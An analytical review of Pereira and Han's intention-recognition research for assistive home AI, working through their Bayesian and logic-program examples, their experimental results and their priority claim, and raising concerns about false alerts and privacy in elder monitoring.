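# Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han on intention-based decision making for assistive AI

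## What did Han and Pereira set out to build?

Between 2009 and 2013, the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han built systems that recognize a person's intention and then use it to decide how to help. Intention recognition, also known as goal recognition, means inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions and their effects. AI researchers have worked on it since the 1970s, and its uses include interpreting stories, monitoring traffic and supporting older people at home.

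Their main example is an older woman who lives alone and is looking for something in her living room. She may want a book, something to drink or the light switch. An assistant has to work out her intention before it chooses a suggestion, because otherwise it can offer little more than a guess.

Pereira, a specialist in logic programming, was a professor at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Han was his doctoral student there. They built the two halves of their system separately and published both in 2009. One was a decision-making program called Evolution Prospection, and the other was a method for recognizing intentions. In papers published in 2010, they applied intention recognition to elder care and the home, and made the recognizer incremental, so that it revises its conclusions as each new action comes in. In 2011 they published a paper joining the two halves in an elder-care assistant,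 as well as a more general account of decision making based on intentions. Han (2012) gathered the work into a thesis, *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation*. In its second part he turns to a different question, whether an ability to recognize intentions helps cooperation to evolve in large populations. A survey of the field followed in 2013.

### The basic concepts

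Han and Pereira take their idea of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees an intention as a commitment to future action. Someone who intends to read this evening has decided to do it, not just wished to, and will keep to that plan unless she finds a good reason to reconsider. Intentions therefore don't usually change from one minute to the next, which gives a program that tries to recognize them some stability. But people do sometimes change or abandon their intentions, and their movements alone may not reveal why. If a woman is looking for a light switch and a neighbour turns on the light, she no longer has a reason to look, and a program that follows only her movements will miss this. Han and Pereira conclude that a recognizer needs information about the reasons behind an intention as well as the actions that follow from it.

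Plan recognition means inferring both an agent's goal and the steps it intends to take to reach it. Designers infer only the goal when speed matters more than completeness. Both approaches usually start with a list of conceivable intentions and the plans that would achieve them. The plans come from a hand-written library or from a plan corpus, a collection of recorded action sequences, each labelled with the goal it served. Such a recognizer can identify only the intentions on its list.

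Intention recognition also depends on the observed person's attitude. Han's thesis, following Philip Cohen and others, separates "intended" recognition, in which people signal what they want, from "keyhole" recognition, in which they are unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. The search in the living room is a keyhole case. The thesis also covers people who resist observation or try to mislead the observer, though a home assistant would rarely encounter them.

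The system relies mainly on two techniques. The first is logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from a set of facts and if-then rules. For example, from the fact that the light is on and a rule that nobody searches for the switch when the light is on, a program could derive that the woman is not looking for the switch. The conclusion is definite, and anyone can trace the rule that produced it.

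A Bayesian network deals with cases in which the facts leave several answers open. It is a diagram whose nodes are variables (she is thirsty, she intends to find water, she is looking around) and whose arrows mark which variables depend directly on which others. The arrows never form a loop. Each node carries a table with the probability of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

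P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

From this the program can calculate how likely an intention I is once it has made an observation O, using P(I | O) = P(I, O) / P(O). The probability of I before the observation is called the prior, and the probability afterwards is called the posterior.

Han and Pereira's intention recognizer combines a Bayesian network with a logic program. The network has three layers, running from reasons to intentions to actions, and the logic program supplies the context. The recognizer passes its result to Evolution Prospection, which generates possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and chooses among them using stated preferences. Han and Pereira intended the system for ambient intelligence, meaning homes and other surroundings with sensors and software that respond to the people in them.

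### The 2013 survey

Han and Pereira explain how they saw their place in the field most fully in *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making* (2013), a ten-page article in *AI Communications*. They sort earlier recognizers into two families.

Consistency approaches, the older family, keep every intention that has at least one plan matching the observed actions. Several intentions often remain, and the method has no direct way to choose between them. For example, looking around a living room is consistent with wanting a book, a drink or the switch, so a pure consistency method would return all three.

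Probabilistic approaches rank the candidates. Most use Bayesian networks or Markov models, which describe how one state or action tends to follow another. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman built the first Bayesian recognizer in the early 1990s by generating networks from a plan library. Christopher Geib and Goldman took the approach furthest in work published in 2009, which handles people who pursue several goals at once, actions the observer misses, and plans whose steps have no fixed order. Han and Pereira regard the Bayesian methods as among the most successful in the field, but object to the assumptions particular models make.

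One of these assumptions is that the prior probability of each intention is fixed. Han and Pereira think it should depend on the situation, since a thirsty person is more likely to intend to drink, whatever she is doing. They therefore include the causes of an intention in the network, so that the prior changes with the circumstances.

Another is that intentions are independent of each other. In practice, one intention may support another or rule it out. Recognizers that use Markov models or learn from a plan corpus typically build a separate model for each intention, so they cannot represent these relations. Han and Pereira argue that this limits them to people who pursue one goal at a time. Their own network can represent intentions that exclude one another, but they had not tested this feature because they lacked a plan corpus in which people pursue several goals at once. They add that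 earlier attempts at the problem had not been tested experimentally either.

The last complaint, that earlier recognizers neglect context, overlaps with the first and applies especially to abandoned intentions. Geib and Goldman had addressed abandonment in 2003 with a separate model that detects when someone has given up a goal. Han and Pereira object that the test involved only three intentions and measured only whether the model detected abandonment, not whether detecting it improves recognition overall. That criticism of the experiment is fair, but the general charge of neglect needs more qualification. According to the survey, David Pynadath and Michael Wellman had used context to recognize drivers' intentions in 1995, and Geib and Goldman had named context as an extension their recognizer needed. Han and Pereira's objection to the 1995 model is that it is not incremental.

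Han and Pereira use the article to argue for their own system as much as to review the field. They are open about this in the abstract, where they announce both a comparison with their recent research and an argument for an "integrative approach". All three worked examples and the only diagram come from their own work. Much of the discussion of other recognizers repeats, nearly word for word, the related-work section of Han's thesis, which prepares the reader for the new method. The three complaints are therefore best read as a list of points where Han and Pereira thought they had improved on their predecessors. Readers who want a neutral account of the field's open problems will have to look further, and for recent logic-based methods Han and Pereira refer them to a longer survey by Fariba Sadri.

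Han and Pereira argue for combining a Bayesian network, which summarizes general statistical evidence about what people tend to want, with a logic program, which reasons about the particular situation and adjusts the network to fit. One large network covering every situation in the home would be slow to compute with and hard to maintain, so they store small fragments, each linking a few variables, and let the logic program select those that apply at the moment. Experts can write or correct a fragment without touching the rest, or a program can learn it from a plan corpus. Sometimes the context leaves only one possible intention, so no probability calculation is needed. Using logic programming also made it easy to connect the recognizer to Evolution Prospection, which was already a logic program.

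These are sensible engineering reasons, though the survey offers no measurements of how much time or effort the combination saves. Han and Pereira's network does not represent time explicitly, unlike dynamic Bayesian networks, which give each variable a separate node for each moment. Instead, the logic program updates the network from time to time. They accept that this is inadequate where conditions change constantly, and they list deployment in real homes as future work.

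### The claim to be first

Han and Pereira also claim priority in the survey. They write that, "to the best of our knowledge", nobody had seriously tried to give intentions a place in a working program based on rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the best expected outcome by its own preferences. They add that decision systems had always taken other agents' intentions as given, and that no one had implemented a system that joined real intention recognition to decision making. The passage appears twice, in almost the same words. Two projects in the survey's bibliography count against the claim. Han and Pereira cite both in the opening section, in lists of places where intention recognition had proved useful, but discuss neither when they make the claim.

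The stronger counterexample is a Microsoft Research project from the 1990s. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a program that tracked how people used the Excel spreadsheet, inferred what they were trying to do and decided whether to offer help. The researchers began with an experiment in which human experts in a separate room followed a user's screen and typed advice that the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often identify the user's goal, but they were usually unsure of it. Bad advice misled users, who took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then misread this as a sign that they had guessed correctly.

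The prototype, which the team first showed to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994, used a Bayesian network covering about 40 kinds of problem. From evidence such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action or pausing after a burst of activity, it calculated how likely the user was to need each kind of help and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment. When the likelihood that the user wanted help passed a threshold, which the user could adjust, a small window opened with suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed.

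Lumière uses intention recognition to drive a decision, within a framework of rational choice. Horvitz and colleagues modeled the whole problem as an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with added nodes for the available actions and the value of their outcomes, with the stated aim of maximizing the user's expected utility. The working prototype mostly relied on the simpler threshold, but the team also experimented with setting that threshold by weighing the benefits of an interruption against its drawbacks. Han and Pereira treat goal recognition and intention recognition as the same thing and cite Lumière as an instance of it, so they could not object that it inferred "goals" and "needs" rather than intentions.

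The commercial product, the Office Assistant, is a weaker counterexample because Microsoft left out the part of Lumière that offered help unprompted. The Assistant, which shipped with Microsoft Office '97 in January 1997, grew out of Lumière and could reason about thousands of user goals, but users saw its inferences only when they asked for assistance. The prototype is enough to refute the survey's claim, which is about what anyone had implemented.

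The other project is closer to Han and Pereira's subject. Honeywell's Independent LifeStyle Assistant was a monitoring system for older people living at home, and the survey cites the account by Haigh, Kiff and colleagues (2004), *The Independent LifeStyle Assistant*. Christopher Geib, whose recognizers Han and Pereira discuss at length, co-wrote that account. Wagner (2002), in *Achieving Global Coherence in Multi-Agent Caregiver Systems*, describes how the system's parts work together. An intent recognition agent estimates what the resident is doing, such as cooking dinner, and attaches a probability. It passes the estimate to specialized programs, each responsible for a matter such as medication, eating or falls. These decide whether to remind the resident, notify a caregiver, send an alert that a caregiver must accept, or raise an alarm with several caregivers at once. Another program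 coordinates their requests so that a reminder about lunch does not delay an alert that the resident has fallen.

As designed, the Honeywell system used recognized intentions in decisions about care some years before Han and Pereira began. It is weaker evidence against them than Lumière is. The responses Wagner describes follow instructions stored in advance (remind her first, then notify one caregiver, then alert another), and Wagner does not work through a case in which a recognized intention changes the outcome. Honeywell installed a version in older people's homes, and a companion paper on deployment by Haigh, Kiff and colleagues (2004) describes a six-month study of it. But Krichbaum's *Pilot Test of the Independent Lifestyle Assistant* (2004) describes the tested system as movement and medication sensors that sent data to a central computer for interpretation, so it is unclear whether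 intent recognition was running in those homes.

The claim to be first is therefore wrong as Han and Pereira worded it, but a narrower claim may be true. Lumière used a recognized goal only to decide whether to offer help and on which topic. In Han and Pereira's later system, a recognized intention can affect the decision at several points. It can give the program a new goal or change which of two options the program prefers. The same intention can lead the program to help a friend but obstruct an enemy. Neither Horvitz and colleagues nor Wagner describes anything that general.

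## How does the system infer what a person intends, and how well does it do so?

The top layer of the recognizer's network holds causes, such as thirst or a liking for television. Arrows run from causes to intentions and from intentions to observable actions. The program mostly reasons in the opposite direction, inferring intentions from actions. Han and Pereira took the lower part of this design from Clint Heinze's doctoral thesis, which described how intentions lead to activities and activities to visible effects, and added the layer of causes themselves.

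### The search in the living room

In *Elder Care via Intention Recognition and Evolution Prospection* (2009), Pereira and Han give every probability in their main example, so a reader can check the result by hand. This version adds the television remote control to the things the woman in the living room may want, along with the book, the drink and the light switch. The network has five causes: whether she is thirsty, whether she likes reading, whether she likes watching television, whether the television is on and whether the light is on. The system can observe only the last two.

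Suppose the light and the television are both on. The tables then give the book a probability of zero, the remote control 0.8 and the light switch 0.01. A drink has a probability of 0.9 if she is thirsty and 0.1 if she isn't. Thirst itself has a probability of one half, so the drink comes to 0.5. These are the priors. A further table gives the chance that she looks around under each combination of intentions, and multiplying the two gives the following:

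| What she wants | Prior | Chance of looking around | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink and remote control | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Drink only | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Remote control only | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.0109 | 0.00109 |

The 0.0109 in the last row allows for the small chance that she wants the light switch. The products add up to P(look) = 0.43109. She wants a drink in the first two rows, so the posterior probability of a drink is 0.27 / 0.43109 = 0.626. She wants the remote control in the first and third rows, which gives 0.40 / 0.43109 = 0.928. The probability that she wants the light switch stays at about 0.01.

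These figures add up to more than one because each intention is a separate yes-or-no variable, and the woman can have several intentions at once. The chance that she wants both the drink and the remote control is 0.24 / 0.43109, or 0.557.

With the light on and the television off, the book is the most likely intention, with a probability of 0.752, followed by the drink at 0.547 and the remote control at 0.504. With the light off, the tables give the switch a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Pereira and Han wrote all these probabilities themselves, so the example checks the arithmetic but not the recognizer's accuracy.

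### The fox and the crow

In the living room, much of the answer was already in the priors: the remote control stood at 0.8 before the woman did anything. Another of their examples makes the problem plainer. Pereira and Han, in *Intention Recognition with Evolution Prospection and Causal Bayes Networks*, adapt Aesop's fable of the fox who praises a crow so that she will sing and drop her cheese. Their crow considers three intentions: the fox may want food, he may want her territory, or he may simply want to please her. The causes are whether he is hungry (probability 0.5) and whether he is friendly (0.01). Pereira and Han report only the probabilities after the praise, but the priors follow from their tables:

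| Intention | Before the praise | After the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.549 | 0.932 |
| Territory | 0.892 | 0.884 |
| Pleasing the crow | 0.038 | 0.090 |

Pereira and Han conclude that the crow can rule out that the fox wants to please her, and should look further into food and territory as possible intentions. Yet the praise more than doubled the probability that the fox wants to please her, and very slightly lowered the probability that it wants territory. Territory ranks high only because the tables give an unfriendly fox a 90% chance of wanting it. The tables also give a fox that wants only territory a 1% chance of praising the crow. Territory remains likely after the praise because the fox can also want food, which would explain the praise.

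The posterior of 0.884 follows from these assumptions. But ranking intentions by posterior mixes what an action revealed with what the designer assumed beforehand. To separate them, the program would have to compare each posterior with its prior.

Pereira and Han's own remedy is to adjust the network to the situation. They add a rule by hand for a crow whose territory is a tree, presumably because a fox has little use for a tree. The rule cuts the chance that an unfriendly fox wants the territory to 1%, and the chance that a friendly one does to zero. The posterior for territory drops from 0.884 to 0.0099, again almost exactly its prior, although the fox has done nothing new. Mistakes are therefore easy to correct, provided someone thinks of the right rule.

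In a second stage, the early system used a planning program to work out how the fox could achieve each remaining intention. The crow could then look for steps he had already taken, including any she had missed. In both plans, the fox praises the crow and waits for her to sing. To get the food, he then grabs the cheese and eats it, while to get the territory, he approaches and attacks. The crow therefore cannot tell from the praise which he intends, but she could find out by eating or hiding the cheese, singing, and watching whether he comes closer.

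The planning stage might have made up for some of the ranking's weakness, but Pereira and Han never work it out in detail for the home. In the elder-care paper, they assume that a library of plans is available and that the system has confirmed that the person wants a drink. The 2013 version of the recognizer has no planning stage.

### Building the network as actions arrive

The 2009 network needed a table covering the combinations of intentions that might make someone look around. Such a table can double in size with every intention added. Han and Pereira, in *Context-dependent Incremental Decision Making scrutinizing the Intentions of Others* (2013), replace it with small fragments. One fragment links a single intention to a single action and carries one number, the probability that the intention leads to the action. Another links an intention to its causes. When the system observes an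 action, it collects the fragments for that action and merges them by a formula called Noisy-OR:

P(action) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The product runs over the intentions the person has, and each q is the number from that intention's fragment. Under this formula, the action fails to occur only if every one of those intentions fails to produce it. For looking around, Han and Pereira set q at 0.9 for the book, 0.7 for the drink, 0.8 for the remote control and 0.2 for the switch. These four numbers replace a sixteen-row table with one row for each combination of intentions. If the woman wants both a book and a drink, the chance that she looks around is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97.

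Noisy-OR achieves this saving by assuming that each intention produces the action independently of the others. In this simple form, it also gives the action zero probability when none of the listed intentions is present, so the recognizer must attribute everything the woman does to an intention on its list. The 2009 table, by contrast, left a 1% chance that she was looking around for some other reason.

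For each new action, the program adds the merged fragments to the network and recalculates the probability of every intention. It then drops any intention that is far less likely than the most likely one, using a cut-off ratio that the designer sets. It repeats this until it runs out of time, then outputs the most likely intention. A dropped intention can return if a later action supports it.

In Han and Pereira's example, the light is on and the television is off. After the woman looks around, the program assigns a probability of 0.71 to the intention of finding the book, 0.50 to the remote control, 0.49 to the drink and 0.011 to the switch, so it stops considering the switch. Then she opens the fridge. The fragments for that action add a new intention, finding food, which becomes the most likely at 0.63. The book is now at 0.57, the drink at 0.55 and the remote control at 0.47.

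The logic program can change this result by resetting the probabilities of the causes. One rule sets the probability of hunger to 0.9 if she last ate more than three hours ago, and another sets it to zero if she ate within the past hour. Suppose it is six in the evening, she ate at half past five and she last drank at two. The drink is now the most likely intention at 0.77, and food falls to 0.21. If she also had a drink at half past five, the book becomes the most likely at 0.60. Recalculating constantly would take a lot of computation, so Han and Pereira suggest doing it only when the network contains an intention that matters, such as an urgent or dangerous one.

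At one in the morning, with a football match about to start, the remote control is the most likely thing the woman wants, but its probability is only 0.21. Han and Pereira's *Intention-based Decision Making via Intention Recognition and its Applications* defines a basic query that treats the most likely intention as the person's intention. An assistant using that query would act as if the woman wanted the remote control, even though the network gives a 79% chance that she doesn't. The paper also provides a query that includes the probability, and a careful designer would use it.

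Logic rules also select which intentions enter the network. In another version of the example, the light and the television are on and a burglar alarm is ringing. The rules exclude the book, the water and the light switch, leaving a weapon as the only thing the person could be looking for. The system reaches this answer quickly, but the answer is certain only because the list of possibilities is so short. Someone who hears an alarm might well be looking for her phone or the alarm's control panel.

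### The test on Linux users

Han and Pereira's evidence from human behaviour comes from the University of Rochester's *Linux Plan Corpus*, a collection of command sequences that students, faculty and staff typed in 2003. Each of the 56 users attempted assigned tasks, such as finding a file with a certain name, using Linux commands. The corpus has 547 sessions, 457 of which the users marked as successful, and covers 19 goals and 43 types of command. Han and Pereira did not test the recognizer on people at home.

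Nate Blaylock and James Allen, who collected the corpus, explain in *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods* (2005) that the data are noisy. They describe a user who was supposed to find a file but kept trying a command that searches for text inside files. Their recognizer predicted the wrong goal for the rest of the session.

Han and Pereira trained the recognizer on all the sessions but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every session (leave-one-out testing). After each command, the recognizer either predicted the most likely goals or, if its confidence was below a threshold, returned "don't know". Precision is the share of its predictions that were correct. Recall is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of chances to make one.

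| Goals named per answer | Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 78.6% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 84.7% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 87.0% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 88.3% | 61.2% |

Dividing recall by precision shows roughly how often the recognizer answered. It answered about 40% of the time when it had to name a single goal and about 70% when it could name four, with an answer counted as correct if any of the four was right. Some silence is reasonable, since many sessions open with a command that only displays the current folder and reveals almost nothing about the goal. An assistant that interrupts people should probably stay silent rather than make a bad guess. But the 78.6% measures the recognizer's performance only when it was confident, not over a whole session.

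Han and Pereira's result still clearly improved on that of Blaylock and Allen, who had reached 37.6% precision and 22.9% recall with one goal per answer. Recall rose along with precision, so the gain did not come simply from answering less often. Han and Pereira also report 14% better precision than the strongest previous recognizer on this corpus, a Markov model by Marcelo Armentano and Analía Amandi.

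Two features of the test make the results look better. Han and Pereira tried a range of thresholds and kept the best result for each row, so they in effect chose the threshold using the test data. Blaylock and Allen did the same, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but both sets of figures are optimistic. Also, when one session was left out for testing, the same user's other sessions stayed in the training data. The test is therefore a better measure of how well the recognizer handles a new task than of how well it would handle a new person.

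A larger reservation concerns what Han and Pereira were testing. The Linux corpus records no causes, and each user had one goal at a time. Under those conditions the three-layer network shrinks to a much simpler formula:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(goal) × P(command₁ | goal) × … × P(commandₘ | goal)

This is a standard method called naive Bayes. The recognizer learned the probabilities by counting how often each command appeared in sessions with each goal, ignoring the order of the commands. It did better than methods that use the order, perhaps because a few hundred short sessions are too little data to learn sequences reliably. The Linux result is good evidence for naive Bayes, but it doesn't test the layer of causes, the merging of several intentions or the logic program.

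### The test on game-playing strategies

Han and Pereira tested the layer of causes on simulated players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns each of them 15 points and mutual defection 10, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 20 and leaves the other with 5. Han and Pereira treated a player's strategy as its intention. They used seven strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and otherwise switches. Each move had a 5% chance of coming out wrong.

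When the players kept one strategy throughout, the recognizer's precision exceeded 90% at high confidence thresholds, even with a single guess. It had trained on every possible sequence of an opponent's moves for games of five to ten rounds, so the test could have contained little that was unfamiliar.

In the harder test, each player could change strategy halfway through a 20-move session by imitating another player. A recognizer given no information about this kept using the early moves as evidence about the later strategy. Giving it the fact that the players had met, and how many points each had earned, raised precision by about 5%. Adding the other player's strategy brought the gain to about 15%.

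Han and Pereira give the example of an older man who plans to go fishing and then hears that it will rain. An assistant might miss the conversation, notice only who told him, or also know what that person suggested he do instead. Whether the news came from the weather forecast or from his three-year-old granddaughter affects what the assistant should infer about his intentions.

The experiment supports their view that reasons help a recognizer follow a change of intention, but the context in the game was unusually informative. A player imitated another with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d was the other player's lead in points. All the payoffs were multiples of five, so even the smallest lead made imitation more than 99% likely. The recognizer also used the same formula as the simulation to predict whether a player would switch. An assistant in a home will have no such formula for how a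 man weighs his granddaughter's advice, so the gains of 5% and 15% are weak evidence of how much context would help there.

Neither experiment used the logic program to reset priors or select intentions, the two techniques that most distinguish Han and Pereira's recognizer from an ordinary Bayesian network. Han and Pereira acknowledge that they had not yet gathered suitable data to evaluate either technique.

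### Limits and later assessments

Han and Pereira assume that another system has already identified each action with certainty. In a home, that system would have to turn signals from cameras or motion sensors into a statement such as "she is looking around", and its mistakes could lead the recognizer to infer the wrong intention. The lack of tests with people who pursue several goals at once also matters, because the living-room calculation depends on that possibility. Han and Pereira add that it remains to be seen how well the method scales.

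The program also handles conflicting intentions restrictively. It merges two intentions that exclude each other into one variable, which works only if nobody could ever hold both. Reading and watching television usually compete, for example, but some people do both at once. Han and Pereira suggest that an extra hidden variable could relax this requirement. The network is also limited because it has no explicit model of time.

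Later researchers have mostly commented on how much work it takes to supply the probabilities. Smith, Belle and Petrick (2022), in *Intention Recognition With ProbLog*, say that one of the 2009 system's main strengths is that it includes environmental causes, but note that the programmer had to set every probability in advance. They built a similar three-layer recognizer for a smart home in another probabilistic logic language, with 8 intentions and 27 actions. It identified the right intention 75% of the time on data generated by a script. They think this accuracy might be enough for reminders to lock the door but would make the system hard to use in real care, where a wrong guess about dinner could prompt someone to take medicine at the wrong time. They attribute the errors mainly to the handwritten probabilities, because an engineer would need to know each resident's habits to set them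 correctly.

Han and Pereira address this problem by learning the fragments from data, as they did with the Linux commands. Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022), in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, had less success with a Bayesian recognizer they trained on simulated people choosing between a lift and a staircase. On short sequences of actions, it was slower than their new method and no more accurate, and on long ones it failed because there were too many possible states. Zhang and colleagues did not run Han and Pereira's program, and they concede that their network may have learned poorly from the data. They think the Bayesian approach could help explain why someone's intention failed, but that building a precise model takes too much knowledge of the setting.

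## How does a recognized intention change what the assistant does?

After the recognizer infers that the woman in the living room wants a drink, the assistant must decide which drink to suggest. Evolution Prospection makes that decision in stages, and Pereira and Han wrote a complete program for it in 2009. The options are water, coffee, tea and juice. Each is an abducible, an option that the program may assume true to reach a goal.

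### Choosing a drink

The process begins with an active goal, which the program takes up when the conditions in a rule hold. The rule here is:

on_observe(drink) ← has_intention(elder, drink)

The arrow means "if", so the program starts looking for a drink if the older person intends to have one. Under further rules, any of the four drinks would satisfy the goal.

The program may then use an option only if some expectation rule gives a reason to expect it and no rule gives a reason against it. All four drinks are expected by default. High blood pressure, trouble sleeping or a late hour excludes coffee, and a late hour also excludes juice. Other rules forbid combining tea with any other drink, or coffee with juice. If nothing else applies, six suggestions remain: each drink alone, coffee with water, and juice with water.

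A priori preferences narrow the options before the program generates any solutions. They favour coffee in the morning, juice above 32°C and tea below 10°C. A preference doesn't apply when the favoured drink is unavailable, so someone whose high blood pressure rules out coffee still gets a suggestion in the morning.

The program uses a posteriori preferences to compare the finished solutions by their consequences. Here it compares them by pleasure, which it scores at 3 for coffee, 2 for tea, 1 for juice and 0 for water, and chooses the solution with the highest score.

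Finally, the program can compare possible courses of future events. Suppose the woman has a medical test tomorrow. In the program, the result will be precise only if today's drink scores below 2 for both sugar and caffeine. Coffee scores 5 for caffeine and juice scores 5 for sugar, so only tea and water pass. A last preference rule favours the courses of events that end in a precise result.

Pereira and Han report these results:

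| Situation | Options before the program compares consequences | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00, 16°C, healthy | All six | Coffee, with or without water |
| The same, with high blood pressure | Juice, juice with water, tea, water | Tea |
| 18:00, 16°C, healthy, medical test next day | All six | Tea or water |
| Midnight, 16°C, healthy | Tea, water | Tea |
| 08:00, 16°C, healthy, with or without a test next day | Coffee, coffee with water | Coffee, with or without water |
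| 18:00, 35°C, healthy | Juice, juice with water | Juice, with or without water |

The designer chose the pleasure scores, and they are the same for everyone, including people who dislike coffee. The designer also chose the order in which health and pleasure count, which Pereira and Han describe as health first and pleasure afterwards, but the program doesn't always follow it. At eight in the morning it suggests coffee even if the woman has a test the next day, although under its rules coffee would spoil the result. The preference for morning coffee has nothing to do with health, but it applies at the a priori stage, so it removes tea and water before the program looks ahead. Pereira and Han note that the suggestion stays the same but don't discuss why. The rules would produce the same problem with juice on a hot day.

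Pereira and Han's caffeine score of zero for tea is another questionable choice. Raising it to 2 would leave water as the only suitable drink before the test. The program could still suggest tea at midnight or to people who have trouble sleeping, because the rules for those cases exclude coffee by name rather than by its caffeine score. Pereira and Han say that a designer could add factors for more complicated situations. Each would need its own rule and a place in the order, and the morning coffee example shows how easily a designer can misplace a rule.

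### Using intentions in any rule

In the 2009 design, the recognizer passes on a goal and has no further part in the decision. In *Intention-based Decision Making with Evolution Prospection* (2011), Han and Pereira turn has_intention into a query that can appear in any rule. Whenever the program reaches the query, it calls the recognizer, which checks whether the named intention is currently the person's most likely one. For example, someone making a drink for himself might take his roommate John into account:

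coffee <| tea ← has_intention(john, coffee)

This rule makes the program prefer coffee to tea if John intends to have coffee. John's intention changes the choice without becoming the goal.

An intention can also make a new option available. In a second example, a general must decide whether to defend a city against an attack. Defending it would save 5,000 people but use up the army's resources. If the general keeps the resources and a third party intends to attack the enemy the next day, an expectation rule makes a joint counter-attack possible. The program gives the counter-attack a 90% chance of winning the war and staying put a 1% chance, so it chooses to abandon the city. The 5,000 people don't affect this choice because the program first compares whole courses of events, counting only the chance of winning.

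Han and Pereira call this design "more general and genuinely integrated" than their earlier one, which is a fair description of what the rules can express. But they make little use of it for assistance in the home. Their later book chapter repeats the drinks program almost unchanged, and has_intention appears only in the rule that sets the goal. A rule excluding coffee when the woman intends to go to bed soon would have shown what the new design adds.

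### The stranger outside

Han and Pereira apply the same method to home security in *Proactive Intention Recognition for Home Ambient Intelligence* (2010). When the system recognizes an intention to break in at night, it can call the police, warn the residents or sound the burglar alarm. One rule excludes the warning if the residents are ill and asleep. Another gives the alarm preference over calling the police if there is a single intruder and the system has detected no weapon, because the residents would rather avoid the disturbance. If the system has detected a weapon, it calls the police.

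Han and Pereira then add a rule that prefers solutions that aren't annoying, and they classify calling the police as annoying. With two unarmed intruders, the earlier preference for the alarm no longer applies, but the new rule still selects the alarm. The number of intruders therefore doesn't affect the choice, although the residents' stated preference depended on it. The later chapter leaves out the annoyance rule, so the program has no rule for choosing between the alarm and the police when there are two unarmed intruders.

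The example starts after the system has recognized the intention, though recognizing it is the harder part. Han and Pereira argue that ordinary burglar alarms react too late, when someone is already breaking the door. They want the system to estimate whether a stranger who keeps staring at the house intends to break in, and to warn the carer or residents early enough for them to turn on a light or call for help.

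The trouble is that burglars are rare and people look at houses for many reasons. Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that one in 1,000 strangers near the house intends to break in, that half of those intruders stare at it first, and that 1% of other strangers stare too, perhaps because they are looking for an address. The probability that a staring stranger is an intruder is then:

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048

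That is about 5%, or roughly 20 innocent people for every intruder. If intruders were ten times as common among strangers at night, the figure would rise to about 34%, and about two in three alerts would still be false.

A 5% chance that someone intends to break in may justify switching on an outside light, which costs little and harms nobody, but it doesn't justify calling the police. The version of has_intention that includes a probability would let a designer set a different threshold for each response, but the intrusion program uses the version without probabilities. Han and Pereira also suggest preparing a response whenever intrusion is among the most likely intentions, even if its probability is low. If the recognizer includes only three or four reasons for staring at a house, intrusion could be among the most likely almost every time.

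### Two people in the kitchen

The examples so far involve one person at a time, but Han and Pereira also consider an older couple in their kitchen. The man is looking for something and the woman is holding a kettle, so they may be making a drink together or cooking. Following the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and John Searle, Han and Pereira hold that a collective intention is more than two individual intentions, because each person must also have some awareness of the other's part in what they are doing.

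To recognize a collective intention, Han and Pereira first treat the couple as a single agent and use the ordinary network to find its most likely intention. The alternative is to infer each person's intentions and beliefs and then look for a combination that fits, but the number of combinations grows quickly and few of them make sense as joint plans. If the most likely intention is making a drink, the system then looks for behaviour that would connect the two people's tasks. One sign is enough for it to conclude that they are acting together, such as the man asking whether the water is ready or complaining that it isn't. If he shows no interest in the water, the system rejects the collective intention, even if he later uses the water for himself.

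The check distinguishes two people cooperating from two people who happen to be in the same room, but it may fail with the couples it is meant for, because people who have made tea together for forty years may do it without asking or complaining. The system would also need to listen to their conversation, which is more intrusive than detecting movement. In *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions*, an interview study from 2026, a carer who used motion sensors had trouble interpreting even movement data when more than one person was at home. Han and Pereira end their example once the system has confirmed the intention, without working out what help it should then offer.

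### Dangerous intentions

Han and Pereira also want the system to alert carers when a resident, especially one with a mental impairment, probably has a "dangerous" intention. Their examples are taking a bath while drunk, drinking alcohol when it isn't permitted, and suicide. Few people would object to an alert about a likely suicide attempt. Alcohol is a harder case, because an adult who can make her own decisions may choose to drink against her doctor's advice. Han and Pereira don't say who decides what she is permitted to do.

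Such an alert also reports something she hasn't done. She might pick up the bottle and put it back, but her daughter would already have heard. Like the warning about the stranger, the alert may be wrong because dangerous intentions are also rare.

There is a good case for some monitoring. In *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, a 2026 interview study, one caregiver described rushing to help after a watch reported that her father had fallen in the yard. In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, a 2025 evaluation, a carer said that sensors had enabled her father, who had dementia and refused all help at home, to go on living alone. But a fall alert tells the carer about something that has already happened, rather than a guess about what someone intends. The evaluation found that even data on actual activity sometimes gave people new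 worries about risk. Carers in the dementia interviews said that frequent checking calls could make a person feel patronized. Alerts based on guesses would probably lead to more of these calls.

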